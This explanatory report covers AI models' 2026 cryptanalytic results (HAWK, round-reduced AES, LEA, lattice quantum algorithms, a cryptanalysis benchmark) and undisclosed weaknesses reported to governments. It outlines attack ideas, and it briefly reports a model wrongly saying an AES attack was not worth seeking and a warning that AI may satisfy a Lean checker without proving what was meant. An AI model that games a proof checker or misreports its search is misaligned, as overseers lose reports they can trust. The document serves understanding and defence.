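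Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for model access. Several agents worked together and had access to published papers and mathematical software. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second agent made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

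### How close people were

Researchers who knew HAWK best thought earlier work had come close to the attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, van Gent says only one modest step had been missing. Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and says finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. The article also reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. This is weak evidence of how long the attack would otherwise have gone undiscovered, because Anthropic had already announced that it existed and where to look for it.

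The modest step had also been available for about a year, and in May 2026 NIST had publicly asked for more analysis of this assumption. Other people were trying to break HAWK too. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would have been far more damaging, because its running time would grow only as a power of the key length. The attack depended on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen spent two days programming it with the help of two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It succeeded 17 times in 2,467 tries at a toy size of n = 8 and never in 51 tries at n = 16. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption. Cong Ling, one of the four people who had proposed the attack, then wrote to NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". For HAWK, that is fair as a statement about who finished first but less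 convincing as a claim about originality, because the model combined tools that people had built, several of them to study this scheme.

### Seven rounds of AES

The best attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 with a single unknown key is only about four times faster than trying every key, so cryptanalysts work mostly on versions with fewer rounds. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, improves on an attack that Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published in 2013.

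Both are meet-in-the-middle attacks, which work inwards from the two ends of the cipher. Eve guesses just enough key bytes to undo the outer rounds, leaving four rounds in the middle. She feeds these four rounds 256 inputs that differ only in their first byte, and records the first byte of each output. A random function could produce any of 2^2048 sequences. Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200, because 25 bytes of internal state determine the sequence. Eve can in principle list these sequences beforehand. If the sequence she observes is on the list, her guess is almost certainly right. A list of 2^200 entries would be useless against a cipher with only 2^128 keys, but by 2013 other researchers had cut it to about 2^88.

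Every key byte that Eve has to guess multiplies her work by 256. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir noticed that one of the bytes only changes the order of the 256 values. If Eve's list records only how often each value occurs, she can skip that guess. Such a record is a fingerprint, a summary that is the same whatever the unknown byte is.

Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that lets Eve avoid a second guess, for a byte near the output end. This byte is harder to ignore because its effect passes through the S-box, the fixed table that AES uses to replace bytes. The table follows a simple algebraic rule, which takes the reciprocal of the byte in a number system with 256 elements, then applies a linear map and adds a constant. Once Eve undoes parts of this rule, her observed values differ from the listed ones only in that all of them have been multiplied by one unknown number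 and had another added.

An example with ordinary numbers shows how a fingerprint can ignore both changes. Suppose the listed values are 2, 5 and 11. Multiplying each by 3 and adding 4 gives 10, 19 and 37, which are the values Eve sees. The gaps between neighbouring values are 3 and 6 on the list, and 9 and 18 in Eve's values. The second gap is twice the first in both cases, so Eve can recognise the match without knowing the 3 or the 4. The real fingerprint, which the model named the Möbius Bridge, combines all the pairs because it also has to ignore the order of the values.

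The first version of the new attack needed about 2^19 table lookups for each fingerprint, which would have made it slightly slower than the 2013 attack. Further tricks cut this to about 400. The running time fell from 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how they are counted, so the attack is 200 to 800 times faster. Nasr and Carlini also timed the main components of both attacks on one machine. The new attack's components ran about 360 times faster than those of the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times faster after the older attack was given the same programming tricks.

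Eve still needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen texts. The attack is no better than before by the usual measure, the largest of its data, time and memory requirements. But a variant that balances the three lowers that measure to 2^96.3, from 2^99 for its predecessor.

The model's first runs ended with reports that AES was too well studied for an attack to be worth looking for. The researcher in charge replied with encouragement but no cryptographic ideas. One message read "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The model found the Möbius Bridge after three days of work on seven-round AES. After a few more days of refinement, it had produced a total of a billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $100,000. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) points out that the model did not decide for itself to study AES.

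Here too, human researchers reported a similar improvement soon afterwards. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) improves the same 2013 attack by exploiting the same reciprocal step in the S-box. An online archive received the paper on 29 July, one day after Anthropic's announcement. The paper contains three separate techniques, so the four researchers had probably begun well before they could have read about the Möbius Bridge.

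### A week to find, a month to check

The AES attack took the model about a week to develop. Nasr and Carlini, who say they are not experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. The attack takes 2^89 steps, so nobody can run it to check. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether the key it returns produces valid signatures.

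They tested it in pieces instead. On a miniature AES with 24-bit keys, the full attack recovered all eight keys they tried. On the real seven-round cipher, they used their knowledge of the key to skip the two stages they couldn't run (collecting the data and building the list), and the rest of the attack recovered 50 keys out of 50. They also tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes, and only the correct one matched the fingerprint.

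A proof in Lean was of limited help because it bounds the chance that random data will match a complete fingerprint by accident, whereas the attack stores only 13 bytes of each fingerprint. The proof also assumes that wrong guesses behave like random data, which nobody has proved. Nasr and Carlini estimate that they would have finished the paper in about a tenth of the time if they could have checked such attacks automatically.

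The cryptographer Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, calls verification the new bottleneck. In his experience, models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. This bottleneck slows research but offers little protection against the most dangerous results, because anyone with a supposed attack on real keys could run it and know within hours whether it worked.

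### LEA, Serpent and McEliece

Anthropic's further experiments produced a larger improvement in attacks on LEA, a less famous cipher. LEA is internationally standardised for small, low-power devices and has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of texts and 2^86 units of work. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted texts, about 17 gigabytes of data, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The remaining 11 rounds still protect the full cipher. In July Anthropic had not settled some details, including why certain keys are harder to recover, but its researchers could test the attack on random keys.

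The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, where published attacks had needed more than 2^70 pairs of texts. Its gains on the Salsa20 cipher, the Poseidon hash function and the old SHA-1 hash function were less than tenfold.

Saarinen, an academic at Tampere University in Finland, did such work without Anthropic's resources, using AI to extend a recent attack on the code-based McEliece encryption scheme. The extended attack recovered keys for five puzzles from a public contest that had closed in 2024, three of them in minutes on a laptop. It works only for particular parameters, which are not those of Classic McEliece, the version that has become an international standard.

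### A benchmark for codebreaking

Individual successes don't show how often a model fails. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 191 schemes, most of them losing entries from four NIST competitions. Each model received a scheme's source code and had to write a program that broke it, for example by recovering a key or forging a message. A separate software container kept the secrets out of the model's reach. The test system ran each finished program again on fresh keys, so nobody had to judge whether an argument was convincing.

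Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the schemes. The researchers knew of none for almost all of the other 142, so they tested weakened versions as well as the originals.

| Model | Schemes with known practical attacks, broken (of 49) | Other schemes broken in at least one version (of 142) | Other schemes broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 7.4% |
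| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 4.4% |

The last column makes the models look stronger than they were. Together they broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of those successes exploited programming errors in the sample code, two exploited gaps in the written specification, and only two exposed a flaw in the design.

One attack was on SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages on small devices. Its 128-bit version skips an initial scrambling step when it has nothing to encrypt. An attacker who requests encryptions of one empty message and one short message can learn the scheme's entire internal state, then run the scrambling backwards to get the key. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, using the same two requests.

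The other flaw was in KINDI, a lattice-based encryption scheme. Its designers had left out a standard safety check, which takes time, because they had a proof that the scheme was secure without it. The proof relied on a lemma that only one ciphertext could decrypt to a given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can give the same key, and used this to recover the secret. Fluri and colleagues had not seen either flaw reported before.

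The scores on the 49 known breaks are harder to interpret, since a model may remember a published attack. AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, is a partial control because the attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many different public values. Four of the six models tested recovered the secret in at least one version of the task, though none used the published paper's main method. Two of them needed only 25 public values, while the paper's simpler method needs about 109.

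In most failures, the model correctly identified the weakness but failed to carry out the attack. None of the models reproduced the SIKE attack within the time limit. The results cover models available by July 2026 and exclude GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked the test.

### Which ciphers look most exposed

Green regards the HAWK attack as the important one of July's two main results. It eliminated a scheme that had a real chance of becoming a standard, using well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He finds the AES attack much less interesting and doubts whether the calculated speed-up would hold in practice. Timings by Nasr and Carlini partly resolve that doubt, but only for separate components.

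Like Cook, he expects the messiness of symmetric ciphers to protect them and worries more about public-key schemes. He thinks too few people have studied the problems behind those schemes, especially for lattices and codes, to be sure that no good attacks remain. The timing reassures him somewhat because the world is already replacing its public-key cryptography and can still change its choices. The LEA result is a reason to be slightly less confident in symmetric ciphers, at least those studied less than AES.

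These are advances in cryptanalysis, but none breaks a deployed system. HAWK was still a candidate, the attacks on AES, LEA and Serpent fall well short of breaking the full ciphers, and SpoC and KINDI had already lost their competitions. However, researchers chose most of the targets and which results to publish, so the list is weak evidence of what the models could not do. Anthropic said in July that it had already begun to audit other schemes.

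## The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, the work of an internal research version of Claude. One gives a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, the type that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. The other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older scheme.

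*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers on 16 November. Some of the cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts from universities and industry. Rumours spread for two weeks, including a false one that somebody had broken RSA. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had seen the result, posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. The title mentioned quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for module lattices of small rank. Before the paper was out, Aaronson could tell readers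 that two standard lattice problems no longer counted as hard for quantum computers. The title alone showed specialists where to look, an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

### Degree and rank

In the small example of learning with errors given earlier, every equation had its own unrelated coefficients, but in a structured lattice one row of coefficients generates many others. For example, in polynomials with four coefficients in a symbol ζ, where ζ⁴ = −1, the row (1, 2, 3, 4) stands for 1 + 2ζ + 3ζ² + 4ζ³. Multiplying by ζ moves every coefficient one place to the right and returns the last one to the front with its sign changed, which gives (−4, 1, 2, 3). Two more multiplications give (−3, −4, 1, 2) and (−2, −3, −4, 1), so the four numbers in the first row determine all sixteen numbers in the four rows.

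Polynomials of this type form a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. A ring is a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply. The degree n of this ring is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, which is always a power of two. Each point of a module lattice is a list of k such polynomials, where k is the lattice's rank. Multiplying every polynomial in a point's list by ζ gives another point of the lattice. Treated as an ordinary grid, the lattice has n × k dimensions.

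ML-KEM-512 has n = 256 and k = 2, which gives 512 unknowns. Its equations have 512 × 512 = 262,144 coefficients, but because of the symmetry only 4 × 256 = 1,024 of them are independent. Cryptographers call the noisy-equation problem Ring-LWE when k = 1 and Module-LWE when k can be larger.

The symmetry also helps an attacker, because one short vector yields n vectors of the same length. Yet Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, that the most practical attacks on these schemes ignore the structure and treat the lattice like any other of the same size. By 2017 cryptographers had quantum algorithms that exploited the structure at rank 1, but these algorithms found vectors too long to reveal a key. The new algorithm also works at higher ranks, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's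 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) attributes its speed to the ring structure.

### Quasi-polynomial time

Quasi-polynomial time lies between polynomial time, such as n³ steps, and exponential time, such as 2^(n/4) steps. Its exponent grows only as a power of the logarithm of n.

| n | n³ | n^(log₂ n) | 2^(n/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^256 |
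| 1,048,576 | 2^60 | 2^400 | 2^262,144 |

For a module lattice of rank k over a power-of-two ring of degree n, Anthropic's algorithm takes roughly

n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps, where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in the rank. If k stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial in n.

Another quantum algorithm from the same month shows how powers of two can lead to a running time like this. Gupte (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem*, studies a problem in which each quantum sample hides the same secret list of n numbers, and only their remainders when divided by q matter. Measuring part of a sample gives a list of n numbers, called its label, and leaves a quantum state that depends on both the label and the secret. When q is a power of two and every entry in the label is 0 or q/2, the state reveals whether a certain sum of the secret numbers is odd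 or even.

Random labels do not have that form, so the algorithm combines samples until they do. Suppose n = 2 and the labels are (3, 5), (1, 4) and (2, 1). Their sum, (6, 10), is even in both places, and any three labels of length two have some combination with this property. The attacker can halve the result and repeat the process with other halved combinations. For labels of length n, each round turns about n samples into one. After about log₂ q rounds, the attacker has used about n^(log q) samples, which is quasi-polynomial when q is a fixed power of n.

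Researchers already had this method for powers of two. Gupte extended it to every q whose prime factors are all small, using an algorithm that GPT-5.6 Sol found in July. Boucher, Fouque and Shen obtained a similar result for powers of a single prime at about the same time.

These results do not break learning with errors (LWE), because the algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of clean samples and the known way of converting noisy equations into them supplies only a polynomial number. Anthropic's algorithm does attack some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE.

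### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA still hold

The cost at real key sizes depends on what the notation leaves out. Let c stand for everything that multiplies log₂ n in the exponent, including poly(k) and any constants. At n = 256, where log₂ n is 8, the cost is

256^(c · 8) = (2^8)^(8c) = 2^(64c).

CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. The effective value of c must therefore be above 1000/64, or about 15.6. ML-KEM-512 is meant to be about as hard to break as AES-128, so an improved attack would have to reduce c to about 2 to threaten that level of security.

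The new algorithm is most effective against schemes that are scaled up by raising n. Doubling n from 256 to 512 would change the cost from 2^(64c) to 2^(81c). With c at 15.6, the exponent would rise only from about 1,000 to about 1,265, whereas the exponent of an exponential attack would double. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep n at 256 and raise k, which is 2, 3 or 4 in the three versions of ML-KEM. If poly(k) were k², for example, raising k from 2 to 4 would multiply c by four and turn 2^1000 into 2^4000.

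FN-DSA, the standard that NIST is preparing from Falcon, is more exposed to this sort of scaling because its larger version gets its extra security by doubling the degree n from 512 to 1,024. Ryan lists it with ML-KEM and ML-DSA as schemes whose key strengths need reassessment.

Aaronson, in an update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), called the dependence on rank the most important new information in the published paper. The running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and the consequences for encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

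Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it is faster than other methods only on inputs too large for anyone to use. In 2019, for example, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method of multiplying whole numbers that takes about n log n steps for n-bit numbers. Their proof covers only numbers with more than 2^(1729^12) bits. The lattice attack is less extreme, but at c = 15.6 it would not become faster than the 2^(n/4) in the table until n reached 16,384, 64 times the degree in ML-KEM.

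The attack would take 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe contained another such universe, the total number of atoms would have only 161 digits. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports Cloudflare's estimate that the attack would also need a quantum computer with at least billions of logical qubits, which are qubits that compute reliably because the machine corrects their errors. Today's quantum computers have only thousands of qubits, before any error correction.

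By comparison, if the step count of Shor's algorithm grows as the cube of the key length, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes roughly 2^33 steps, ignoring constant factors. That is why CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Anyone who stayed with RSA out of fear of the lattice attack would be relying on a scheme that could be broken by a far smaller quantum computer than the lattice attack needs.

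### How much the attack may improve

CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect a better version soon, and leaves open whether improvements would make real keys easier to break. On whether the standards are broken, Ryan says "Not yet". He points out that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether such an attack succeeds. According to Otto, Anthropic concluded from its own tests that the method could not become a real threat, although the company now has somewhat less long-term confidence in the two standards.

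The SIKE attack improved rapidly, which supports some caution, but it was practical from the start. The lattice attack has to improve by hundreds of powers of two just to match the methods it is meant to replace, and CIRG's estimate already includes a round of optimisation. Ordinary refinements are unlikely to close that gap, but a second new idea could, particularly one that weakened the dependence on rank.

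Ryan advises people whose systems already use these schemes to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of keys or ciphers is more likely to expose data through some mistake. He expects NIST to need weeks or months to work out what the result means. CIRG's advice is mainly for people making new choices. It recommends the highest security level that an application can support. In ML-KEM, a higher level means a higher rank, which gives this attack a much larger exponent.

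It also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems that let operators replace a scheme quickly. It recommends that standards bodies approve more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen one backup for encryption, HQC, whose security is based on error-correcting codes.

### The case for unstructured lattices

The other three papers, in CIRG's words, "strengthen the theoretical foundation" of cryptography built on unstructured lattices, which the new attack cannot exploit. The best-known part of that foundation is Regev's 2005 theorem that anyone who could solve random instances of learning with errors could also, with a quantum computer, find fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. A designer who relies on learning with errors therefore does not have to assume that random keys avoid some easy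 special case.

Theorems of this type give little guidance on choosing key sizes. The conversion in Regev's proof adds so much work that a cryptographer cannot use it to calculate how many operations a particular key would withstand. Stronger foundations make a hidden weakness in the problem less likely, but cryptographers still need estimates based on the best known attacks to choose key sizes.

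Anthropic also reported that it found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG regards these results as meaningful evidence that unstructured schemes can resist quantum computers. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search, because a short search that finds nothing can mislead, as Claude's first runs on AES did. CIRG has therefore asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each.

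Giving up the structure makes keys much larger. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured encryption scheme, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, twelve times the 800 bytes of ML-KEM-512. Designers chose structured lattices to keep keys small, and the new algorithm is the clearest sign yet that this choice may sacrifice some security against quantum computers.

Unstructured lattices have also come under new attacks. In September, Hu (2026) proved in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* that an ordinary computer can distinguish noisy equations in n unknowns from random data in about 2^(C · n / ln ln n) steps, for some constant C and for certain combinations of modulus and error size. Subexponential means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, but here it grows only slightly more slowly, since the divisor ln ln n is about 1.8 when n is 512 and only about 2.6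 when n is a million. Hu's proof assumes unrelated random coefficients, so it does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that also run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and are separate from Anthropic's work. The unpublished weaknesses that US agencies announced two days after the four papers appeared are also separate from Anthropic's work.

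### Chen's algorithm and machine-checked proofs

Cryptographers had faced a more alarming announcement two years earlier. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen released *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which described a quantum algorithm that would solve learning with errors in polynomial time for certain ratios of modulus to error. Chen concluded that a quantum computer could find fairly short vectors in all lattices. ML-KEM's parameters fell outside the algorithm's range, but the result would have removed much of the reason to trust lattice-based cryptography.

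Specialists began checking the paper, and eight days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in the ninth step. Chen acknowledged the mistake but did not know how to fix it.

Something similar happened in August 2026, when Daniel Simon, of Amazon's cloud division, claimed in a draft to have a polynomial-time algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, as fprox describes in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*. A fast enough solution to this problem that needed few samples would break lattice schemes. By 15 August, Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had refuted Simon's claim. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), they showed that the algorithm discards too much information to succeed, so a better proof could not fix it.

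Anthropic released its papers together with proofs in Lean. Anyone trying to formalise Chen's argument in Lean would have got stuck at the ninth step before announcing anything. In November, cryptographers could therefore take the algorithm seriously from the first day and immediately start estimating the resources needed to run it.

A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that the statement means the same thing as the paper's English wording. Martin reports that, according to Anthropic, only AI models have done this check. Richard DeMillo also notes in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that formal correctness does not guarantee a match with every published claim.

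The distinction can matter a great deal for statements about running time, which depend on what counts as a step. In 1979 Adi Shamir proved that a program could factor a number in steps proportional to the number's length, provided that each multiplication counted as one step however long the numbers were. The theorem is correct but useless to a codebreaker, because the numbers become far too long to store. A reader of a formal proof about an attack has to look for assumptions like that in the definitions, because the proof checker will not flag them.

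Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, partly because an AI system may satisfy the checker without proving what people wanted. Checking proofs in Lean still appears worthwhile. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. The company's authors have since retracted three papers because of a sign error, none of which included Lean code.

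Researchers could test the attack on seven-round AES in pieces. They have no comparable way to test a quantum algorithm that needs more than 2^1000 operations, so a proof is the main evidence that it works. A laboratory that kept such an algorithm secret could check its proof in the same way, without showing it to outside experts like those who caught Chen's mistake.

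## The weaknesses reported to governments but not published

In early December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed the findings were theirs. Neither the government nor the companies named the weak schemes or explained how an attack would work. Outsiders have only official statements, advice on what to replace, and a few remarks from people with inside knowledge, whereas they could run the HAWK attack and check the lattice proofs themselves.

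### The rumours of November

Claims that an AI laboratory could break RSA spread on social media from October, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a page that tracked the evidence. The claims reached a much wider public on 25 November, when Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the laboratories were withholding one or more "bombshells" in codebreaking. He predicted that some new algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems", but said he was much less sure what the discoveries were. Two days later he narrowed the claim, saying that his specific information concerned a theoretical breakthrough that posed no imminent danger to any deployed system.

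The more alarming version of the rumor kept spreading. Elon Musk said he had heard from a few people that a laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's federal information security office announced on 30 November that its experts were reviewing the claim.

Anthropic's lattice papers came out the same day and turned out to be the breakthrough Aaronson knew about. He wrote that all he had on dangers to current encryption was rumours "whose chain of custody I can't trace". *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), observed that the papers left those rumours unanswered and asked whether the results would have come out promptly without the leaks.

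Part of Aaronson's first post turned out to be right. The laboratories did hold unpublished results about deployed cryptography, but nobody has confirmed that any of these results breaks a deployed system.

### The warnings of 2 December

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and sets the rules for protecting the United States' classified and military networks. On 2 December it issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies acknowledged what the AI companies had discovered but denied that the discoveries posed an "immediate and widespread threat".

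The NSA also published its own warning, which Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reproduces. The agency wrote that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", present "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two documents.

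The three agencies' statement and the NSA's are compatible on a close reading. The agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so it could still be immediate for a few targets or become widespread within a few years. The NSA was assessing the combined threat from the discoveries and quantum computers. It was also addressing owners of networks whose data may have to stay secret for decades, and it warned them that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later.

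Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the accompanying guidance told organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use, move to the current version of TLS (the protocol behind secure websites), and set priorities for equipment they cannot update. Matishak and Martin add that the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods it does not approve for national security systems. Some of these methods are common in secure websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not call any of them broken. It left the lattice-based standards in place and suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

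Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the warning reinforced the need for organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to migrate faster. He recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the government's guidance and urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had been briefed on "something" and could not yet give all the details. He described what was at risk: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Prince as saying that there are worse things than cracking 2,048-bit RSA. That remark is hard to use as evidence, since he may have been hinting at a discovery or simply ranking possible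 disasters.

Some headlines went well beyond the official wording. The title *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes to the agency a claim it did not make, and the article itself acknowledges that no AI company had publicly announced a break of RSA.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On 5 December the two companies confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had "separately found" the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", and they "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematical principles, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

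The companies said they had promptly told the US government and had consulted officials closely about the content and timing of any disclosure. They now limit who can see the findings and are keeping the methods and exact discovery dates secret. They are also bringing forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The word "separately" leaves open whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, other laboratories with similar models could probably find it too. If they found different ones, cryptography in current use has at least two newly discovered weaknesses.

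*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a fuller account the next day, without naming sources. By this account, private talks with the government had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the laboratories to pause this work.

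"Enough computing power" could mean two things. The laboratories may have an attack that would work on real keys but needs too much computing power to run, in which case anyone who stole the method and had enough hardware could use it. Or they may have partial results that they expect their models to develop into an attack with a longer search, in which case there is no finished attack to steal yet. VandeHei's description of progress on the mathematics fits a continuing search slightly better. The companies' statement shows they have at least some definite results.

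### Which schemes the statements point to

The joint statement places the weakness "in the underlying mathematics", which rules out one of the likelier explanations of the rumours, a flaw in the software or chips that generate keys. Better software would not repair a mathematical weakness. Attackers have recovered real RSA keys before without any new mathematics. America 2.0 recalls that in 2012 researchers obtained the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had generated them with too little randomness, and that in 2017 a flaw in Infineon's security chips made many 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys practical to factor. AI systems are good at finding programming errors, so another flaw of this type would have been unsurprising.

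The statement also makes SHA-3 and AES unlikely sources of the weakness. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use hash functions from the SHA-3 family, so a serious weakness in those functions would have affected the post-quantum standards. Neither standard uses AES, but systems that adopt ML-KEM normally still encrypt their data with AES or a similar cipher, so the migration that the government and the companies recommend would not fix a weakness in AES. The weakness is therefore almost certainly in older public-key cryptography, which is based on factoring, discrete logarithms or elliptic-curve discrete logarithms.

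It is much harder to tell which of these problems has become easier. Prince's remark covers RSA and elliptic curves, but a large quantum computer would break both. Someone who wanted people to be safe from every known threat would therefore list both even if the new weakness affected only one.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, whose analysis Tsai quotes, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA and a 384-bit curve called P-384 might be acceptable for a short time. The best published attack takes about 2^128 operations on a 256-bit curve and 2^192 on a 384-bit one. To illustrate why curve size could matter, suppose a new attack reduced both exponents by a third. Breaking the smaller curve would then take about 2^85 operations, which a machine performing 2^60 per second could complete in about a year. Breaking the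 larger curve would still take about 2^128, as many as the published attack needs for the smaller one.

But the NSA had preferred larger keys for years. Its earlier list of approved algorithms already required P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so it may only have been enforcing an old rule when it told operators to remove the smaller sizes. Mowshowitz's timeline of these events, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), gives Valsorda some support. It records that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a very common 256-bit curve. Google may have acted on private knowledge, or both companies may have been responding to the public guidance.

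Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He reasoned that a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without great progress in building quantum computers, which nobody had mentioned. The NSA's wording supports this, since it lists the discoveries separately from its concerns about quantum computing. However, a method that greatly reduced the size of the quantum computer needed to break today's keys would bring the danger closer without progress in hardware. The public statements make it less likely that such a method was found, but do not rule it out.

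### How serious the weakness could be

The NSA's advice on RSA is some evidence against the worst case. Breaking a 3,072-bit key with the number field sieve, the best published factoring method, takes nearly four million times as much work as breaking a 2,048-bit key. With a method whose work grew only as the cube of the key's length, it would take about 3.4 times as much. Anyone able to break 2,048-bit keys could then probably break 3,072-bit keys too, and the NSA would have little reason to suggest the longer keys even as a stopgap. The agency was advising the owners of its own country's most sensitive networks, which it has strong reason to protect.

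On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, claimed online that there was a proof of P = BQP. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every yes-or-no problem that quantum computers can, which would make factoring easy in theory. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied the claim, according to Mowshowitz, who describes Shkreli's post as trolling. The denial offers little reassurance about RSA, because someone could find a fast factoring method without proving P = BQP.

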